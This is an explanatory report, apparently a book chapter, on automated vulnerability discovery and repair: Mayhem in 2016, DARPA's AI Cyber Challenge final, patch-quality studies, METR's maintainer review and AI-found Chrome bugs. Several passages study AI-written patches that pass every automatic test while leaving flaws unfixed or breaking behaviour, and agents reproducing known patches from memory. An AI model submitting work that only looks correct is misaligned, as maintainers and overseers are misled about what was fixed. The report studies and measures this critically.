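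Mayhem came last of the 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368, and the winner, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) from Carnegie Mellon, had 113,555. LegitBS noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. If idle programs earned points as they had in the machines' final, much of every team's score came from simply taking part, so the gap of less than 2% between Mayhem and the next team may understate the difference in their abilities.

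The match was also an imperfect test in other ways. Players told Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, that the human contest used perhaps a dozen very hard programs, whereas the machines' final had many easier ones. The organisers' system also swapped the sender and receiver labels in the network traffic it gave to teams. A person could spot the error and correct for it, but Mayhem could not interpret the data until its team leader, Alex Rebert, spent a night fixing the problem, which was human help that the earlier contest had forbidden.

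Mayhem still surprised its opponents. While a PPP player was working on a bug that had looked too awkward to exploit quickly, Mayhem used it to attack his team. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, knowing that Mayhem did not hide back doors in them, as human teams sometimes did to catch anyone who reused their patches.

Team Shellphish had also qualified for the human contest and used Mechanical Phish alongside its human players. The system used people's inputs to a program as starting points for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues reported that this method produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found, including some too deep for the system to reach alone. The team finished tenth, but nobody knows how it would have done without the system.

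Brumley headed the company behind Mayhem and was faculty mentor to PPP, which gave him an unusual view of the human contest. In a short table in the 2018 article, he credited people with abstraction, intuition and creativity, and machines with precision, brute force and scalability. Mayhem could precisely track combinations of program states that were too complicated for any person to follow. People had a sense of which code looked suspicious, and brute force was most useful once somebody had decided where to look. People could also invent new kinds of attack, and Brumley gave the example of timing attacks, which work out a secret from how long a program takes to respond.

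The table fits the evidence about the tools of 2016 well. Mechanical Phish reached deeper with human inputs, and Mayhem failed on mislabelled data that people understood at once. But there is little evidence that this division of labour will last, mainly stories from one contest about systems that combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. If the division is permanent, machines should continue to need people to tell them where to look. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems had to search large real codebases without that help.

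## Finding vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge

The systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge had to work without human guidance, but the organisers gave them places to start. Each scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that passes whatever data a tester chooses into one part of the software. A harness for the cinema's ticket machine might pass any string of characters straight to the code that reads an order. Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), even a serious flaw earned nothing unless some input could crash the software through a harness. The organisers built the challenges on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so the code came ready for fuzzing.

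DARPA announced the results of the 143-hour final in August 2025. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 real projects and contained 63 known flaws (40 in C and 23 in Java), nearly all of them planted. In 32 challenges, a system had to find flaws that a proposed change introduced or exposed, and in the other 16 it had to search the whole codebase. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system could score only by finding a real one. Five more challenges had no harnesses and did not count towards the score.

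The planted code was not in the public version of each project, so a system could have compared the competition version with the public one and searched only the differences. DARPA warned teams that this would probably get them disqualified.

### Points and ranking

For each challenge, a system's score was

score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + verdicts + groupings).

The maximum of 2 points for a proof, 6 for a patch and 1 for a verdict on an alert fell steadily to half by the deadline:

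time factor = 0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time).

A system could earn up to 7 more points per flaw by stating correctly which proof, patch and alert belonged together. A wrong grouping lost as many points as a right one would have gained. Points were also multiplied by an accuracy factor of 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* was the share of a system's submissions that were correct. This factor was lenient, since a system that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

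Suppose a system proves the ticket machine's flaw with three quarters of the time left and submits a good patch with half the time left. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Pairing them correctly adds half their sum, about 3.1, for a total of 9.4. The proof accounts for less than a fifth of that total, so the final ranking mostly reflects how well the systems repaired flaws and kept running.

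The table gives the final scores, the points for proofs alone and each team's spending, all from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | of which C | of which Java | Spent on models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
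| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | $600 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, scored 79% more than Trail of Bits, a New York security company. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the United States and South Korea, finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Theori lost 16.3 points for incorrect submissions, most of them patches, and would otherwise have come second.

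Team Atlanta, the winner, had a much smaller lead in discovery than overall. Only 27 of the 173 points separating it from Trail of Bits came from proofs. Team Atlanta's closest rival at finding flaws was 42-b3yond-6ug, which came sixth overall because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission software. Leaving out Lacrosse, whose system failed early, the best discovery score was 1.7 times the worst, while the best final score was 3.7 times the worst.

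### How many flaws did the systems find?

DARPA published two sets of percentages for the same results. Andrew Carney, the contest's programme manager, reported on stage at DEF CON that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%) (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The competition administrator later recounted the planted flaws and got 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also give. The counts of flaws found and patched did not change, so DARPA raised the percentages to 86% and 68%. DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) still used the old total of 70 in September.

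The corrected press release also wrongly describes 68% as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that the teams patched. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws but 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

The 86% also combines the results of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts and accuracy rates imply that, without duplicates, Team Atlanta submitted 43 correct proofs, 42-b3yond-6ug 41 and Theori 34. Trail of Bits, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish had 28 each, and Lacrosse had one. These counts include some real flaws as well as planted ones, so the best system found at most 68% of the planted flaws.

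The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, six in C code and 12 in Java. The software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, and every team had found at least one. They do not explain the increase, but the teams had submitted many crashes, and working out which came from separate flaws takes time. These discoveries are the best evidence that the systems could do more than solve exercises, but they can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

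### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reports of flaws. Carney's slides define a task as one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a grouping, so $152 is not the cost of both finding and fixing a flaw.

The $152 figure also does not seem to be the cost of a new result. The teams together spent $359,000 on computing and language models, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But after removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions, of which about 430 were correct. DARPA probably counted repeated proofs of the same flaw as separate successes. Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

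The cost is about $830 for each of the 430 correct submissions, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, but the second figure includes the cost of seven systems doing much the same work, including patching. One system's costs are more useful to a prospective buyer. According to Trail of Bits (2025), its system spent $39,600, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. That is about $1,400 per vulnerability found, with the cost of the patches included.

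Trail of Bits also calculated what each team spent per point. Theori's figure, $151, is unrelated to DARPA's $152. All these figures cover only the running costs of the final. Each finalist had also received $2 million after the semifinal to develop its system for another year.

The budgets themselves did not hold most teams back. Together they spent $82,000 on models, less than a quarter of the $350,000 available.

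### What ordinary fuzzing could find

The finalists combined old techniques with new ones, so their total of 54 does not show what language models added. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same 63 flaws. Nearly every finalist built on this method, in which many fuzzers run at once and share any input that reaches new code. The researchers ran it three times under laboratory conditions and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

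Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. C programs manage their own memory, and memory mistakes tend to cause crashes that a fuzzer can detect. Java manages most memory automatically, so its security flaws are more often logic errors, such as accepting a file name that leads outside the folder the program is supposed to stay in. Random changes to an input seldom produce such a name.

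A simple baseline changes how the ranking looks, as the idle system did in 2016. Fuzzing under good conditions found at least as many planted flaws as five of the seven finalists. The comparison puts the finalists at a disadvantage, because their systems had to handle dozens of challenges without help and spend part of their resources on repair. The baseline had neither constraint and had three attempts.

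The 54% doesn't mean fuzzing would find half the flaws in real software either. In some projects, including the networking tool Shadowsocks, the organisers deliberately planted flaws that a fuzzer could find easily, because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Projects that OSS-Fuzz covers should have relatively few such flaws left, since they have already been fuzzed. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues note that a longer run, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs might have found more flaws than the baseline did.

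### Where language models helped

The finalists together found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage over fuzzing to language models.

Many programs accept only input in a strict format. Suppose the cinema's machine receives its orders as compressed files and rejects any file that doesn't unpack properly. A fuzzer that changes a few characters will usually corrupt the file, so the faulty calculation never runs. A language model can read the code that unpacks the file, write an order for zero tickets and compress it correctly. Reaching several of the 22 flaws required input that used compression, unusual text encodings or complicated document formats. Reaching others required meeting conditions that a random input would almost never satisfy, like the voucher code that symbolic execution can solve.

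Models could also use a recent change to the code as a hint, which an ordinary fuzzer ignores. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system such a change, and the other seven were in challenges where it had to search a whole codebase. Where the challenges with a code change contained planted flaws, the change ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, which a model can read in full. The models' advantage was therefore greatest where the organisers had already narrowed the search.

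The teams relied on models to very different degrees. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written from interviews before the results came out, reported that Fuzzing Brain produced about 90% of its proofs by having models reason directly about the code, and turned to fuzzing when that failed. Theori used conventional analysis tools to list thousands of possible flaws, then had language-model agents work out which were real. Trail of Bits mainly used models to write small programs that generated good starting inputs for its fuzzers. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and gave models a supporting role.

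These choices match the scores surprisingly well. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which relied most on models, had the two highest scores for proofs in Java, where fuzzing was weak. Apart from Lacrosse, they had the two lowest in C, where fuzzing was strong. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in C after spending only $1,100 on models. Team Atlanta invested heavily in both approaches and did well in both languages. With seven teams, this pattern is only suggestive, especially since some systems failed partway through and Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on the Java challenges from one project.

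Fuzzing Brain provides the most direct evidence that language models helped find flaws. It relied almost entirely on language models and parallel fuzzing, and it found several flaws that the fuzzing baseline missed. But nobody has rerun a finalist's system under the same conditions without its language models. Zhang and colleagues considered such tests too expensive, so they could not measure how much each technique contributed.

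Models could be useful for discovery even though they were often wrong. Team Atlanta wrote that combining many different methods works only if there is a way to judge which results are correct. The crash test did this for discovery, and a bad suggestion wasted only a little computing time. Fuzzing Brain therefore ran thousands of agents at once, expecting most of them to fail. According to Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, many specialists had begun it expecting traditional program analysis to win. Because every crash could be checked quickly, these specialists could use models without having to trust them.

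### What the finalists missed

If the 54 flaws in DARPA's total are the same ones that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the finalists together found 32 of the 34 that fuzzing could find. Individual systems missed many more of these supposedly easy flaws. Zhang and colleagues attributed these misses mostly to engineering.

Some projects didn't follow the usual OSS-Fuzz setup, so the systems' tools failed to start. One image library used a different testing framework, and the PDF-handling project PDFBox downloaded its own fuzzer instead of using the teams' modified version. Building Wireshark, a network analysis program with 4.9 million lines of code, produced 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks. Some systems threw away valid proofs because they tested them only once or with the wrong detection tool. Shadowsocks had five separate flaws on different lines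 of the same function, and several systems treated them as duplicates.

Several of the researchers had built finalist systems and might prefer to blame engineering problems, but the examples are specific, and the fuzzing baseline shows that a basic technique could find these flaws when it ran properly. The examples also support Carney's remark on the DARPA podcast that the scores reflected how the systems performed in the contest but understated what they could do.

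Neither the finalists nor the fuzzing baseline found the remaining seven flaws, two in C and five in Java. The two in C were in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. To trigger them, an input had to pass through cryptographic calculations, and the models kept making mistakes in the steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models a tool to check each step.

One of PDFBox's harnesses contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. A hang leaves little evidence of its cause, so the systems had trouble telling one hang from another. The flaws that were easy to trigger also stopped the program before it could reach the deeper ones. A person would probably have fixed the first flaw and kept searching, but no team had its system attempt repairs during a search.

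These flaws may seem much easier to someone reading the source code than they are for a system that has to prove them. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), a blog post by curl's lead developer, reviews the six flaws planted in the project and calls them rather straightforward. Three were in code for invented communication protocols, one of which the organisers had named "totallyfineprotocl". In another, the code copied text from a web server into a 64-character space without checking that it would fit. The developer thought that modern tools could probably find all six and that future contests should be harder.

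Yet two of the six were flaws that no finalist triggered. The most likely explanation is that noticing a missing check and constructing an input that reaches it are different tasks. The contest gave discovery points only for the second, so a system that correctly identified the faulty line but couldn't produce a crash earned none, although a maintainer might have found the report useful. This strict rule kept false alarms out of the results but undercounted the flaws the systems had noticed.

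The developer's review also raises doubts about how realistic the challenges were. Because the organisers chose to write new flaws, they added features to curl that nobody would want, which may have made the flaws easier to spot. The developer had not looked closely at the other projects and acknowledged that their flaws might have been harder.

### Why 37% to 86% is not a trend

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws. DARPA presented the rise to 86% as a sign of how far the technology had advanced in a year. The systems surely improved, but the two tests were too different for the figures to show by how much.

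In the semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Together, the systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The final used many more projects, all of which came with the standard OSS-Fuzz tools. It also gave systems either one change or the whole codebase, whereas the semifinal had given them a project's recent history of up to 100 changes, any of which might have introduced a flaw.

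Conditions were also much tighter in the 2024 semifinal. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), each system had four hours and $100 of model use per challenge, on a fixed set of machines. For the final, teams could design their own computing setup and train their own models. They had about $940 of model credit per challenge and three unscored practice rounds to find faults. The models had also improved by then. A smaller rule change helped too. The semifinal counted only crashes caused by an approved detection tool, but the final counted other reproducible crashes as well.

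The extra model credit can't explain the whole rise. 42-b3yond-6ug spent about $21 per challenge on models in the final, well under the semifinal's limit, and still had the second-highest discovery score. More computing time, a year of engineering and the practice rounds may have helped that team more.

The fuzzing baseline gives the clearest reason for caution in comparing the two rounds. Ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, found 54% of the flaws in the final, well above the 37% found by all the semifinal systems together, many of which did use language models. Fuzzing had not improved that much in a year, so much of the difference must come from the choice of flaws, the time allowed and how well the software suited the tools. Measuring how much the systems themselves improved would require running the 2024 versions on the 2025 challenges with the same time and money.

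## Repairing, judging reports and staying running in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a machine could confirm a bug by rerunning the crash, but it could only partly check a repair. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls patching partially verifiable, because automatic checks can show that a patch is plausible but not that it is correct. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the organisers therefore had people assess the patches after the contest.

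### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In the patch review by Zhang and colleagues, people rejected 38% of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 46% of the 57 such patches from MultiRetrieval. Both agents had an easier task than the finalists because they worked on one flaw at a time and did not have to find it first.

The patch that spoiled the colours at the edges of pictures was for libavif, a library for reading and writing images. When the library converts an image from one colour format to another, it calculates each pixel partly from its neighbours. The patch mishandled those neighbours, and the project's tests didn't check the resulting colours.

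Limiting how many times an endless loop repeats can also create a new fault. Suppose the cinema's ticket machine looks for a free seat by moving from one seat to the next, and never stops if every seat is taken. A limit of 500 steps fixes the hang, and the tests pass because the test cinema has 100 seats. But in a hall with 600 seats, the machine may report that the show has sold out when 100 seats are still free. A proper repair would stop the search when it gets back to the seat where it started.

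Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) sorted 145 wrong patches, all from newer agents working on the same 63 flaws. Some patches had more than one fault.

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke the program's normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or type of data | 15 |
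| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers could not agree | 4 |

Better tests could catch many of the patches that changed normal behaviour, since somebody could write a test for the edge colours. The 15 patches with the wrong kind of protection are harder to catch that way. In one challenge, based on a flaw in the logging program Log4j, many agents still allowed a risky kind of lookup for certain approved protocols, when the right fix was to turn it off. Somebody has to decide that the lookup should be off before a test can check for it. The four disputed patches show that sometimes there is no single right answer even for informed reviewers, though such cases were rare.

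### What improved by 2026

For the same study, Team Atlanta gave the 63 flaws to ten combinations of agent software and model, all current in February 2026. Each had up to three attempts per flaw and saw the error messages from any that failed. The researchers read all 630 patches. The best combinations repaired about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About 20% of their passing patches were still wrong, down from 38%.

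These figures imply that the best newer agents passed the automatic checks on about 56 flaws, three more than the older agent's 53. The number of correct repairs rose by about 12, so the automatic checks missed most of the improvement. That counts against a simple version of the idea that AI improves only where a machine can check the work. Perhaps a model that understands code better writes better patches even when no test rewards the difference.

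The researchers ran each combination only once, so the best of the ten results was probably due partly to luck. The weakest combination repaired about 36 flaws, barely more than the 2025 agent, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong.

Team Atlanta also tested whether a model could choose good patches. An agent using GPT-5.3 Codex received several patches for the same flaw that had all passed the automatic checks, and chose one without further evidence. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, its choices beat those of every individual agent for almost every number of candidates, and tied with the best agent's for the rest. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more didn't reliably help. A model can evidently judge some aspects of a patch that tests miss, at least when it can compare alternatives.

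Later reports suggest the problem persists. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarised a September 2026 benchmark by Shen, Li and colleagues, in which counting a flaw as fixed whenever the known crash stopped overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, only about 55 of every 100 apparent fixes would pass the fuller checks. The agents also often reproduced the developers' patches from memory, a problem DARPA had tried to avoid by planting new flaws.

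EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026) reported a test by the password company 1Password in which ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,080 patches. More than half did not fully remove the flaw. But the patches covered only six flaws, so the results are better evidence of how consistently the models handled those six than of how well they repair security flaws in general.

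### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Ordinary programming has the same problem. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the main benchmarks for coding agents, gives them real issues from open-source projects and grades their solutions with each project's tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers of such projects would accept the code. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

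Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI contributions that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic score. LeadDev put the share rejected at between half and two thirds, depending on the model. Because maintainers can be inconsistent or demanding with anyone's work, METR also had them review code written by people. After METR adjusted for those reviews, the share of AI contributions that passed the tests but fell short was still about half.

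This is close to the 38% to 46% that reviewers rejected in the security experiment, but the standards differed. The security reviewers asked whether a patch removed the flaw without causing harm. The maintainers also rejected code for poor quality, which can include code that works. METR also cautioned that the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit on what they can do.

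Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, and a different sound solution can fail them. Such errors make a model look worse than it is, while the errors METR studied make it look better.

The evidence on trends is mixed. METR found that acceptable code seemed to be improving more slowly than benchmark scores, though it considered this evidence weaker than its main result. On the contest's flaws, however, correct repairs improved faster than passing ones. This may be partly because the older agent already passed on 53 of 63 flaws, leaving its successors little room to raise that number. The room left on a benchmark can therefore make progress look smaller or larger than it is.

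### How well the finalists repaired flaws

The finalists had to find flaws, manage dozens of challenges and decide which patches to submit. The table uses data from Zhang and colleagues and leaves out duplicates. The numbers of correct patches are calculated from the accuracy rates they report.

| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Patch accuracy | Correct verdicts on 13 alerts | Points lost to inaccuracy |
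|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | 6 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | 5 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | 7 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 1.1 |

Of the 202 patches submitted, 99 were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 incorrect ones. Together, the other five systems were correct 82% of the time, a much higher rate than that of the two agents in the laboratory experiment. Before submitting a patch, the more accurate systems tested it against several proofs of the same flaw, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch.

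All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, but a system that was right 80% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 about one time in twelve. Shellphish was also selective. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting, so that it could choose among the candidates. It had proved 28 flaws, so it left most of them unpatched. Fuzzing Brain had the lowest accuracy of all, yet it repaired more flaws and earned more points for patches than Shellphish. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful a system was, although a real maintainer would lose time on the wrong patches.

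Together, the systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they had found, in an average of 45 minutes according to CyberScoop. They repaired only 12 of the 25 real, unplanted flaws that Zhang and colleagues later counted. The organisers had first counted 18 real flaws, of which the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. There are too few flaws to explain the difference between the two languages, but the results suggest that success on planted flaws overstates success on real ones.

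The systems found 86% of the planted flaws and repaired 68%. The repair rate was almost bound to be lower because a system usually needed a proof of a flaw before it could write a patch, so the gap doesn't show that repair was harder to automate than discovery. Given a proof of every flaw, the best agents of early 2026 correctly repaired 71%, while ordinary fuzzing had found 54%. The contest does show clearly that repair was harder to check.

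The finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could, but failed on nine that at least one agent had repaired. Zhang and colleagues attribute those nine failures mainly to missing proofs, overloaded schedules and breakdowns. The finalists and both agents all failed to repair seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, so systems that relied on a crash report to start repairs had almost nothing to work from.

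Yet some systems could generalise from one flaw to another. Three identified the five flaws in Shadowsocks as the same mistake repeated, and fixed instances they had no proof of.

### What 13 alerts can show

42-b3yond-6ug judged ten of the 13 alerts correctly, the most of any system, followed by Shellphish with nine. Eight of the alerts were valid, so a system that always answered "valid" would have been correct on eight.

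Those two systems asked a language model to judge each alert. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were more cautious and answered "valid" only when one of their own crashes matched the alert's location, so they could never identify a false alert. Team Atlanta's system still marked two false alerts as valid because it had matched crashes to them. Fuzzing Brain looked for a matching crash first and then asked a model, but it too submitted only "valid" verdicts. Theori compared each alert with its own list of suspected flaws. If it found no match, it called the alert false but changed that answer if new evidence appeared.

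With 13 cases, the difference between ten and eight correct means little. A system with a true accuracy of 62%, or eight in 13, would still get ten or more right about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 46% to 95%, without adjusting for the fact that the best of several systems was picked after seeing the results. Telling a system that is right 77% of the time from one that is right 62% of the time with reasonable confidence would take about 70 alerts.

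The teams also had little reason to work on this task, since verdicts earned them only 36 of the 1,227 points they scored, or 3%. Kim and colleagues report that Team Atlanta set aside $500 of its $50,000 model budget for judging alerts. The results may therefore reflect the teams' priorities as much as the abilities of language models.

DARPA also set a narrower task than real triage. Kim and colleagues explain that a valid alert had to describe a crash that an input could cause through one of the supplied harnesses. The competition therefore did not test whether the systems could decide if a flaw mattered to anyone, or which of several flaws to fix first.

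Systems did much better at grouping their findings by flaw, and got 91 of 99 groupings right. Besides confirming the flaw, a proof made most of the links easy, because a system that writes a patch in response to a proof already knows that the two belong together. Seven of the eight failures happened because the patch was wrong. Only three groupings linked a patch to an alert without a proof, and one of those was correct.

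### Theori's gamble

Before the accuracy penalties that cost it second place, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0.

Team Atlanta and Theori took opposite views of risk. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits wrote that its own system, Shellphish's and Team Atlanta's never submitted a patch without a proof. Team Atlanta had disabled its system's ability to submit such patches after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. Theori let its system submit up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof.

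Theori's reasoning made sense under the scoring rule. Suppose a system has submitted one correct proof and one correct patch for the ticket machine, worth 8 points at full value. If it adds one wrong patch, its accuracy falls to two thirds, but it loses only 0.1 points. With two wrong patches, it loses 0.5 points. A correct guess about another flaw could earn 6 points, so a few guesses were worth submitting even if each was unlikely to be right. But with ten wrong patches, the system would lose 3.9 points, nearly half its total.

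Theori's problem was closer to the last case. Zhang and colleagues found that its wrong patches, like Fuzzing Brain's, came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. They think this was probably because the systems wrote many patches in parallel and didn't remove enough duplicates. But Team Atlanta credited Theori with three correct patches that had no proof behind them, which could have earned up to 18 points. Guessing may have gained Theori about as many points as it lost, and a stricter limit on repeated guesses might have kept it in second place.

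### Systems that stopped

The final ran in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system scored in all of them. Trail of Bits' system was competitive through the third phase and Theori's through the fourth, but both almost stopped scoring after that.

Zhang and colleagues could only suggest causes, because the teams chose which records to send to the organisers and each system ran on many machines at once. The most likely trigger was a third-phase Wireshark challenge, whose compiled files could fill a system's disks. According to Theori's records, its models were also still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase, so its system had apparently failed to clear away finished work.

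Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software left it with only four patches that counted. Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly, which may help explain why it spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available.

Team Atlanta's winning system also had faults. It kept signalling that it was running on the Java project POI, where it did no useful work. It limited each repair to 30 minutes so that it could handle many challenges at once. For one Wireshark flaw, building the program used up most of that time, though one of the team's patching agents could fix the flaw when given longer.

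Team Atlanta found an even simpler mistake hours before the submission deadline. The team had told its system not to patch test harnesses, which the system recognised by the word "fuzz" in a file's path. A last test used projects with "ossfuzz" in their names, and the team realised that the system could mistake the code it was supposed to repair for harnesses and leave it unpatched. None of the projects in the final had such a name.

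Team Atlanta had planned for failures it couldn't foresee by building three largely separate systems for finding flaws. They used different methods and shared little code, so one could fail without stopping the others. This duplication was expensive, and the team spent more than any other, but having separate systems probably did much to keep it scoring to the end.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques (ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent) would have finished in the top three. Nobody tested such a system, but the scoring rule makes the claim plausible. If it had found the 34 flaws that fuzzing found in the laboratory, and its submissions had kept 85% of their full value, it would have needed correct, properly grouped patches for about 18 of those flaws to pass Theori's 210.7 points. MultiRetrieval repaired 31 of the 63 flaws when it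 had a proof of each. Reliability would have been the hard part, since the laboratory tests avoided the scheduling and resource problems that stopped real systems.

### Separating judgment from engineering

Full disks, exhausted memory and broken submission software were engineering failures with plain symptoms that a machine could check, such as a disk with no free space or hours without a submission. A person watching the system would probably have noticed them, but the rules allowed no human help. These failures are strong evidence of how hard it is to build a large unattended system in two years, but almost no evidence of whether language models have good judgment.

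These faults were hard to prevent partly because the test that would reveal them was slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues list three practice rounds, with two, 15 and 30 challenges, the last held three weeks before a final with more than 50. A fault that appeared only after several days, or only on an unusually large project, could easily go unnoticed in all three. Mayhem's fault in 2016 had also gone unnoticed because its practice sessions were short. Developers can clearly measure whether a system stays running, but they get few chances to do so under realistic conditions.

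Theori's penalty came from a policy its designers had chosen in advance and from what looks like poor control of duplicates. The designers knew the scoring formula and could calculate how much a wrong patch would lower their score, but they couldn't know how often their system would be wrong on unfamiliar software. Their mistake was partly in forecasting and partly in engineering, so it's weak evidence about an AI system's ability to weigh risks.

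The patches that passed every test but were still wrong are the best evidence of a gap in judgment. They appeared in laboratory experiments without scheduler crashes or full disks, so engineering trouble can't explain them. Writing a correct patch required knowing what the software was for, which data it could trust and which behaviour its users relied on. The alerts were also meant to test judgment, but there were too few to measure it.

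The final ranking combines all of these factors. Its largest gaps come from breakdowns, so it is a poor guide to which system understood software best. The engineering failures may also be the easier ones to fix. Zhang and colleagues noted that no finalist had tried using language models to help its system handle unfamiliar build setups and similar irregularities, even though coding agents already spend much of their time reading error messages and trying again.

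## Vulnerability discovery in real software since 2025, and the backlog in triage and repair

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had a list of the flaws they had planted, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in real software. A company that announces thousands of AI-found vulnerabilities may be counting what its model flagged, what reviewers accepted or what developers fixed. In Anthropic's largest campaign, the model flagged sixty times as many vulnerabilities as developers have fixed.

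### What the finders reported

In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that two of the company's research teams had introduced in November 2024, found a flaw in the database SQLite before attackers could use it. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a SQLite flaw but couldn't identify which one, Techzine reported. Google Cloud believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. However, the case involved only one flaw, and the analysts already knew there was something to look for.

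Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reported that the company had fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150 of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Language models wrote candidate fixes for most of them. One bug that Google's agents found had been in the code for more than 13 years. By late July, Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome security bugs that year, according to SecurityWeek. A count of fixes is harder to inflate than a count of findings, but Google did not break the total down by severity or say how many of the bugs its own AI had found.

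Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* described a tool from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, that had produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. These had led to 12 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with another dozen in progress. Part of the gap presumably comes from scanning private code, whose flaws rarely receive a public entry.

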